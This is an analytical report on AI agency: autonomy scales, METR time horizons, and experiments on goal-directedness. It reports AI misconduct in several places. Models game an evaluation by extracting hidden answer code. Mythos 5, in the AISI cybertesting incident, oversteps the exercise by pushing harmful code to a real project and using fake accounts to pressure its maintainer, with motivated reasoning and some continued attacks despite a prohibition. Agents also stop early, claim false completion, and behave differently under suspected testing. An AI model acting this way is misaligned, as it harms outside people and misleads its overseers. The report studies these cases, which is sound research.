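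The same system can run at any level of autonomy, so moving up the scale cannot be what turns it into an agent. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency, while one that can use many kinds of software but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Householders have let thermostats switch the heating on without permission for more than a century, so acting without supervision does not by itself make a device an agent.

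To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose first running an agent on a task alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the task with a person who at first only approves actions, then gives advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to succeed. This test mixes autonomy with competence, since a clumsy agent that never consults anybody would fail alone and get a low rating. Permission settings can also mislead, because a nominally level 4 agent operates at close to level 5 if its user clicks "yes" to every request without reading it.

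### Planning over long tasks

A coding agent that builds a program overnight has to put the work in order, keep track of what it has tried and change the plan when something fails. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how well agents handle long tasks using the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

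METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. The testers collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and average the successful times. Where they lack reliable times, they use estimates. They then run the AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve to the results, which one can write as:

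P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. If an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and b is 1, it should complete 80% of two-hour tasks, because 1/(1 + 2/8) = 0.8, but only 20% of 32-hour tasks.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the study's main authors reported a roughly sixfold increase in the nine months after the study appeared, or a doubling about every three and a half months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that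 would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The pace is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

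An 8-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. METR's January post gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and about two minutes for one model's attempts at making coffee.

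A program can make a long plan without much agency, as a route planner does when it lists every turn from Lisbon to Warsaw. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Nobody could write out the steps beforehand, so an agent that completes such a task has almost certainly adjusted its actions to their effects, as agency in the plain sense requires.

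The horizon does not show whose goal the agent is pursuing. METR supplies the goal and states it as clearly as possible. If an attacker slips the agent instructions through a web page, the agent is just as competent working for the attacker as it was for the programmer. A high score also does not necessarily mean that the agent did the assigned work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

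### Filling in an underspecified goal

Most instructions at work are vaguer than METR's. "Make the website faster" doesn't specify which pages, for which visitors, or what the owner would give up for the extra speed. An agent given only that instruction must work out these details itself.

One could observe this by giving an agent the same vague request, to make a website faster, for a charity whose visitors mostly have old phones and for an architect whose clients come to look at large photographs. An agent that shrinks the pictures on the charity's site, but leaves the architect's alone and speeds up the server instead, has worked out what the speed is for, whereas one that shrinks the pictures on both sites has only applied a default.

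Present systems fill gaps like these routinely, though less well when the missing part requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models are better at designing tests, however. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

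Using defaults to fill in missing details is not a sign of agency, because even a new thermostat uses its factory setting when no one has chosen a temperature. Interpreting a request well isn't a sure sign either. A chatbot asked for a birthday poem decides nearly everything about the poem, then does nothing until the next message. Interpretation does change how much of the result the user has chosen. A website owner who asks an agent for a faster site has decided very little, and if the pictures come out blurred, she may find it hard to say whether the agent disobeyed her.

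### Keeping a goal across obstacles and interruptions

In 1890, the American psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way they press against it and never go round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way he climbs it or finds another route. He keeps the same destination and changes his path when something blocks it.

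An experimenter can look for this pattern by blocking the usual route to a goal and seeing whether the system finds another. She can also interrupt the work to see whether the system resumes it, or secretly finish the job to see whether the system stops. The last check matters because a machine that simply repeats a movement also looks persistent, but it would carry on after the job was done.

A thermostat can compensate for an open window by keeping the heating on for longer. But it has only one way of warming the room, so if the boiler fails, it goes on calling for heat. A route planner can find a new way round a closed bridge, within the limits of its map. A coding agent has many more alternatives. If a software library won't install, it can try an older version, choose another library or write the missing function itself. With notes saved from the previous session, it can also resume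 after an interruption.

Of the six capabilities, persistence by varied means is the best evidence of agency in the plain sense. If a system changes its methods as needed to reach the same result, it is hard to explain what it does without mentioning that result. Surviving interruptions adds less evidence, because a washing machine can resume its cycle after a power cut, and a person with severe amnesia is still an agent even though she cannot return to yesterday's work.

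People sometimes mean a more worrying kind of persistence, where a system carries on after its user has told it to stop. This is a loss of control, but it need not involve a goal, as with the driverless lorry. Experiments have to distinguish a system that merely fails to stop from one that carries on because it is pursuing a goal.

### Starting work unprompted

By December 2026, OpenAI's dots could send email and buy things through accounts their users had connected, and they could start a job without a new request. Starting unprompted and acting without approval are different capabilities, and a system can have either one alone. In OpenAI's example of the cheaper television, the dot proposes the refund without being asked but waits for approval. The coding agent waits for someone to describe the software, but may then work until it has finished without asking for anything.

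The levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe do not obviously cover an agent that starts work without a request. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so even a level 5 agent begins with a request from somebody. The user may also be another AI agent, as when a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. An agent can therefore start work without a prompt from a person and still be acting on a request.

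Many simple devices start without being prompted. An alarm clock rings at the hour its owner chose, and a smoke alarm sounds when it detects what its maker designed it to detect. To learn more from an unprompted start, one can use the activity log to find the event that triggered it and ask who chose that event. If the user had told the dot to watch the price of the television, the dot would be responding to a preset trigger, as a smoke alarm does, but with a better sensor. If nobody had mentioned televisions or refunds, the dot must have related a new fact to some general aim, such as saving its user money, and selected an action that served that aim.

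A system gives evidence of agency when it relates facts to an aim, not when it merely acts without a prompt. A chess program selects its moves the same way whether it or its opponent starts the clock. Working unprompted mainly changes who chooses the tasks. A personal assistant who rebooks a cancelled flight while her employer is asleep was already an agent when she waited for instructions, and she still works for him, though he no longer chooses all her tasks.

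### Setting or revising its own final goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means to something else. Coding agents constantly set subgoals. They install a library or write a test without being told to, because the requested software needs it.

It is difficult to tell a new final goal from a subgoal by watching an agent. A coding agent that begins to collect spare computing time, for example, may need it to run its tests. An experimenter could adapt the trick of handing out the mouse's cheese by lottery, so that extra computing time no longer helps with the tests. If the agent learns of the change and keeps collecting, it is apparently pursuing computing time independently of the original goal. The experimenter would still have to rule out habit and check that nobody had trained the agent to collect computing time for its own sake.

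In ordinary use, a coding agent works on the software someone asked for and does not try to choose a different purpose. Finding out whether models ever pursue goals that nobody gave them requires experiments on their behaviour.

Requiring a system to set its own final goals would exclude too much. A guide dog doesn't choose to want its dinner, and people don't choose to be thirsty or to love their children. People can reflect on some of their goals and drop them, as a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes hopes to do, but this is closer to moral agency. The requirement would also include too much if choosing a goal needed no reasons, because a program that picked its daily goal at random from a list would, in a sense, set its own goals without weighing them. A machine that gave up one final goal for another because it had weighed them both would certainly be an agent, but a machine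 could be an agent without ever doing so.

### Four dimensions instead of one scale

A system can have some of these capabilities without the others, so a single scale of agency would hide many differences between systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It does not require an AI agent to have mental states like a person's. Three of the scales are below, where "person" means whoever directs the system.

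| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Automates one task under a person's direct oversight of the rest | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a complex series of actions | Masters a family of similar tasks |
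| 3 | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works across different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals | Covers most areas of human thinking |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Covers all of them |

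Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings, and it depends on the size of the effect and where it happens. The effect scores 1 if it is minor, 2 if it is substantial and lasting, and 3 if it approaches full control. The environment scores 1 if it is simulated, 2 if the system can affect the outside world only through people, and 3 if the system can act on physical things directly. The published levels equal the sum of the two scores minus 1, so they run from 1 to 5. A system that can only observe gets 0.

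Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the last four systems in the next table. The ratings of the test items (the thermostat, the route planner and the coding agent) are this report's own, based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Route planner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
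| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The thermostat automates a single task and has a small but physical effect on the room. It therefore ranks level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on efficacy and above ChatGPT-3.5, which can affect the world only through its readers. The route planner also depends on a person to turn the wheel, but it has to assemble a long series of turns to reach its one goal. The coding agent runs unattended in ordinary conditions, manages many subgoals, and can write documentation as well as code.

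The agent's efficacy is the hardest to rate, because other people's computers are neither simulated nor quite physical, and the agent can change them without anyone's help. Level 3 seems fair for an agent with access to a company's live systems. If its owner confines it to a disposable copy, the rating drops to 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such changes, noting that the same model can have very different profiles depending on where people deploy it and what software they connect to it.

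The top level of goal complexity combines interpreting vague objectives with setting new goals, which should be kept separate. An intern who works out what her manager meant by "tidy up this report" hasn't given herself a new goal. On this scale, progress in understanding instructions could look like progress towards machines that set their own goals.

A larger difficulty is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity measures how complex a goal is, but not whether a system has one. They hold that something is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot affect its environment, and that everything above those minimums is a matter of degree. The thermostat gets a 1 for goal complexity only if keeping the room at 19 degrees counts as pursuing a goal. To decide whether it does, we still need a test like changing what the switch does.

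### A threshold or a gradient

An engineer could improve a thermostat one part at a time. She first adds a timer, so that the heating comes on before breakfast, and then a weather forecast, so that it comes on earlier on frosty mornings. Next she has the thermostat record how the temperature changes each time it operates the switch, use the record to predict the result of each setting, and choose the setting with the best predicted result. If the careless electrician returns and wires it to the air conditioning, the record will show after some readings that switching on makes the room colder, and the thermostat will stop doing it.

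Unlike the device she started with, the finished one meets the plain definition of an agent, but it is hard to say exactly when this changed. If the device needed a month of readings to notice the wiring mistake, we might hesitate to say that it registers the effects of its actions. We would hardly hesitate if it needed five minutes, but no exact length of time in between marks the boundary. Even so, anyone who spent a cold night in the house could tell the two devices apart.

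People's judgments of how far an AI system caused a harm seem to change rather abruptly at one point. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a study in which about 160 people each read one of three stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user orders the hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In the third, the AI chooses both the aim and the method. Participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

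| Who decided | AI's rating | User's rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants shifted responsibility from the user to the AI once the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. This fits the plain definition of an agent, which allows the goal to come from someone else. The evidence is only indirect, because Carro and Lagnado asked about blame and causes, not agency. They also used only three stories, so they couldn't tell whether responsibility would shift gradually across a series with smaller steps. Participants also considered more than who chose the means. When the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than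 an AI that had done the same thing.

In the plain sense of agency, then, the change from tool to agent happens within a narrow range, as a system begins to take account of what its actions do. The improved thermostat makes this change with very simple equipment. Most of what impresses or alarms people about coding agents develops gradually after that, as tasks get longer, instructions get vaguer and approvals become rarer. None of these trends has an obvious point at which a machine becomes a different kind of thing.

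A series of small steps can add up to a large difference, and doubtful cases in the middle don't make the cases at the ends doubtful. Midday and midnight are clearly different, even though no sharp line separates day from night. Some people conclude from the lack of a sharp line between thermostats and coding agents that a coding agent is only a very elaborate thermostat, but the same reasoning would make every thermostat a simple coding agent.

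People who need a sharp line can draw one, as legislatures do when they set the voting age at 18. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer who gave the agent new software or moved it to a new setting would have to renew the certificate. A hospital could then set a limit of level 3 for any system that handles prescriptions, and nobody would have to believe that a machine becomes an agent at level 4.

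## Experiments on whether present AI systems pursue goals

Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that an AI system pursues a goal. The system might keep adjusting its behaviour to reach the goal when circumstances change, as the mouse on the ice did when the experimenter moved the cheese. Something inside the system might represent the goal. Or the system might work towards an outcome that no user had requested and that was not in its instructions, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that a machine has only its user's goals.

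Imitation might also explain all of this evidence. Language models learn from text, much of which describes people pursuing goals. Perhaps a model that writes "I'll try another route" has no goal of its own, just as a crime novelist who writes out a detective's deductions has no murder to solve. A related suggestion is that the model is only following instructions that were vaguer than their author realised.

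The comparison with the novelist is limited because she decides whether her detective is right, while a coding agent can't decide whether its program runs. Somebody who imitates a chess player well enough to beat strangers is still playing chess. Imitation becomes a competing explanation when it predicts different behaviour from goal pursuit, which happens when the goal requires something different from what usually happens in similar texts.

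### Finding the way through a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate mazes. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity they could record. They showed it the whole maze as a grid of text characters, and at each turn it reasoned in writing and then moved one square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. A standard algorithm finds the shortest route from any square, so the researchers could mark every move as right or wrong.

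The model made a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always did so on open floors, and did so about two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference, so the model had not just picked up a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

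Another set of mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. The imitation reading makes a different prediction here, and the results fit it fairly well. Keys in games nearly always open something, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that this association from training competed with the goal in the prompt. But it rarely kept the model from the goal, which the model reached in 99% of the runs with a useless key.

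The researchers looked for the goal inside the model by training a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. This network identified 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. On average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, though it was less precise about walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often still aiming for the goal when it went wrong, but had an inaccurate picture of the maze.

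That figure calls for some caution because there are only four directions to choose from, and two are often equally good, so some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed map also fitted the model's moves slightly less well than the real maze did (82.5% against about 87%), so some of the map's inaccuracy may come from the smaller network.

The researchers also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. After the model had finished reasoning, they could predict the first move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before it started reasoning, they could predict the first move only 42% of the time, but they could predict the first five moves in a row 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. So the model's activity contained a little information about its moves several steps ahead.

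Information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does, so Arghal and colleagues tested whether the map they had found affected the model's moves. They replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The moves changed only when they did this at every layer of the network at once. Replacing activity at a single layer, at the points in the text from which they had read the map, had no effect. The model represents roughly where its goal is, but the experiment has not shown that the representation they found guides its moves.

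### How hard models try

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be putting in the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

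Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model that uses all its skill still scores 1, so this measure differs from those that count only success.

The researchers tested each skill separately to estimate what a model could do. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a good estimate required several. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when measuring was its only task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once,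 wrote that it should probably measure again, and built the tower without doing so.

The models did better at carrying out a plan. In one task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all of their ability. The ranking of the models stayed much the same from task to task, so the measure seems to reflect something about the models themselves. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

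The imitation reading can explain the skipped measurements, because people who write about building something seldom report measuring each part ten times. Another explanation is that the models had the goal in the prompt but also a competing one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. The researchers' measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

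The newest of these models dates from early 2025 and most are older, so the scores are weak evidence of how much effort current models make. The method will stay useful longer than the scores because it keeps us from assuming that any model that fails at a task lacks interest in it or that any model that succeeds is devoted to it.

### Stopping early and drifting

An agent that is asked for a hundred examples, returns sixty and says the work is complete may never have been trying to find a hundred. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with tasks in which each item was fairly easy and the hard part was continuing. Agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a given description in the code of a public software project. A separate program checked each item and ignored repeats.

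Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks with a target of 50. With a target of 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition, and giving them a checklist did not help.

The researchers then varied the software around the model. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4 on 36 tasks, run in a simple loop and in LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

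| What the surrounding software did | Simple loop | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the model's commands | 31% | 17% |
| Also refused to let it stop early | 47% | 22% |
| Also kept track of progress and removed repeats | 69% | 78% |

In LangGraph without any help, two-thirds of the items that the model submitted were repeats. Preventing it from stopping made only a modest difference, so stopping early was not its main problem. The repeats suggest that it was still pursuing the goal but had lost track of what it had already submitted. General-purpose memory systems raised GPT-5.4's success to 72%, which also suggests that much of the failure was due to forgetting.

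In a harder set of tasks, the agents had to make small edits or corrections that each passed a check. They completed none of these tasks without tracking and 25 to 50% with it. But some of the persistence came from the tracking software, which sent the model back to unfinished items and blocked it from quitting. The improved results are therefore weak evidence about the model alone, though what matters to an owner who wants her hundred items is how the model and software perform together.

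Agents can also drift from the goal they started with. In a 2025 technical report on goal drift, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over a long session. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the session. The imitation reading would lead us to expect this correlation, since it holds that the model continues its own recent text at the expense of its instructions. That reading less easily explains how the best agent kept to its goal for so long.

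### Preferences that no prompt supplied

In all these experiments, somebody gave the model its goal. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for preferences that the models already had. They described hundreds of possible outcomes, presented them in pairs, and had each model choose one from every pair. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it, with some random variation around the number:

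P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If μ is 2 for x and 1 for y, and σ is 0.5 for both, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences could be represented by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. This is impossible if the preferences are circular, as when a model prefers a piano to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a piano. They found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences and that the numbers fitted their preferences better. A developer is unlikely to have asked for some of these preferences, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

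Critics doubt that answers like these reveal anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that language models' apparent cultural values shifted considerably when only the presentation of the questions changed. If a model ranks honesty above loyalty in one version of a question and below it in another, there may be no fact about which it prefers.

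The two findings are compatible, because a model can answer consistently within one format and differently in another. The imitation reading also explains both. People write as if health were better than illness and peace better than war, so a model that reproduces what people write will have fairly coherent preferences. The wording of a question will affect whose writing the model reproduces. The imitation reading can also explain the preferences that no developer wanted, since training text contains plenty of prejudice.

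Coherent answers are weak evidence of a goal. Choosing "peace" on a questionnaire does nothing to bring peace about, and we would learn more by watching what a model does when it has software to operate. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI agents this way, in invented workplaces where nobody had asked for anything harmful and all the equipment worked. In one example, an AI system that summarises patient records for a hospital overwhelmed with emergencies proposes uploading the records to an outside service to process them faster, which would expose confidential data.

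Chen and colleagues found similar harmful choices across the models they tested, and attribute them to the agents' own decision processes. But a simpler description fits the hospital example: the system had a job, a nurse and a doctor were in a hurry, and it gave speed too much weight and privacy too little. The system was also asked which actions it *could* take, and uploading was one of them.

The rate of harmful choices depended strongly on the persona the model was given and on whether the situation was presented as real. The effect of persona fits the imitation reading, since a model told to be a certain character will write what that character would do. The second effect doesn't favour either side, because a sensible agent would also act differently if it thought nobody could get hurt.

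### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations.

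Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds. In the worst case, the model submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

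Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI explains the behaviour as an attempt to complete the exercise. The model's instructions contributed to the behaviour: they did not forbid such actions, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look as though no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside the bounds of the exercise.

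Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and inserted into its summary up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about what it was doing.

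With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

An explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, but facts about who would suffer did not. One would expect this of a system that treats its instructions as the limits of the job and gives little weight to anything they leave out. The three remaining replays are harder to excuse, although the prohibition appeared in the model's summary of its work, where it carries less authority than a direct order from a user.

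The model's reasoning was also one-sided. It often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

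The imitation reading explains a surprising amount of this. Security exercises do contain invented people and planted clues, so a model continuing that kind of text would tend to find clues everywhere. Imitation would also explain why the model's answers differ from its actions, since it would answer a direct question about harm as a careful assistant would and continue a half-finished break-in as a hacker would.

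It does less to explain why similar models behaved so differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. When a model held back, they also examined the reasons it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
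| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same company and were presumably trained on much the same text, so the text probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training which rewards finished tasks may favour models that believe whatever would let them finish. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence is indirect.

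GPT-5.5 never attacked, mainly because it ran into obstacles, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports. But in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes its surroundings are real.

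Mythos 5's behaviour in these exercises fits the plain definition of an agent. It looked for routes to the protected data, and when some were blocked, it dropped them and tried others. An imitation that chooses its steps by whether they will work is hard to distinguish from the pursuit of a goal, at least during the exercise.

The evidence that the goal was the model's own is much weaker. Everything the model did to the maintainer was a way of getting the data AISI had asked for, and an order not to attack usually stopped it. A taxi driver who drives on the pavement to get a passenger to the airport on time is still going where the passenger asked. The passenger never asked him to endanger pedestrians, and he may not want to hurt them, but he cares too little about whether he does.

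Calling the models "reckless" may credit them with too much awareness in some runs, because a reckless person knows about the risk. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Nobody assigned the weight that Mythos 5 gave to finishing. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about its origin, that weight is a by-product of training and would carry over from one user's task to the next. It is a disposition about how to pursue goals, not a final goal such as harming software projects. An experimenter could test for such a final goal by giving the agent the protected data halfway through a simulated attack. An agent attacking only to finish the exercise would then have no reason to continue.

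## Arguments that machines can only ever be tools

Suppose that experiment came out the other way, and an agent kept attacking after it had the data. Some people would still call the agent a tool, because they think nothing a machine does could make it anything more. To defend this, they need an argument that covers every possible machine. Function essentialism, the view that a made thing always keeps its maker's purpose, can't do this, because a maker can intend to make something other than a tool. Four other arguments may do better: that machines only follow orders, that their goals belong to other people, that they have no intentions, and that they are not alive.

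### Following orders

In the 1840s, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed and never finished. The Engine, she wrote, could not originate anything. It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have since turned her remark into an argument about all computers:

1. A computer does only what people have ordered it to do.
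2. Something that does only what others have ordered originates nothing.
3. Something that originates nothing can only be a tool.
4. So a computer can only be a tool.

Lovelace herself made a narrower claim, about one machine, to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers. She also warned that people who have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. She expected that the Engine, though it could originate nothing in her sense, would produce results that nobody had. Astronomers had repeatedly calculated about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion, and only 101 agreed exactly from one calculation to the next. Lovelace thought the Engine would eliminate the errors of calculation.

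Turing (1950) gave the best-known reply. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but that lack of evidence does not show that there could be none. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, the right program would make it mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too, and Lovelace's remark was about the programs she could imagine.

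Turing also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. This is a good reply to the claim that machines never surprise us, but it does little to show that a machine could be more than a tool, since the weather surprises us too.

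Turing's proposal for a "child machine" is a stronger objection to the argument. Instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, he suggested writing a simpler one and educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal more likely. A teacher who uses rewards doesn't need to know the rule the pupil ends up following. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, though his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

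Developers train language models without writing the rules that the models acquire. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, contrasts a model with a lift, which is safe because of how engineers built it, not because it obeys safety instructions. A language model receives written instructions, which it has to interpret and doesn't always follow. In simulated replays of its attack, Mythos 5 sometimes carried on after researchers had told it not to.

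A defender can answer that the computer still carried out every multiplication its program called for. But the argument seems convincing only if we confuse two meanings of "does only what people have ordered." The phrase can mean that the computer performs each step its program specifies. That is true of every computer, but it doesn't show that computers originate nothing. Brain cells also only follow the laws of chemistry, and we don't conclude that people originate nothing. The phrase can also mean that the computer does only what somebody intended, which would support the conclusion but is false of trained systems.

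Mathematics now provides the clearest cases of machines producing something new. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The AI's proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but a day after the release it appeared that no human had understood it. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane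 can be exactly one unit apart.

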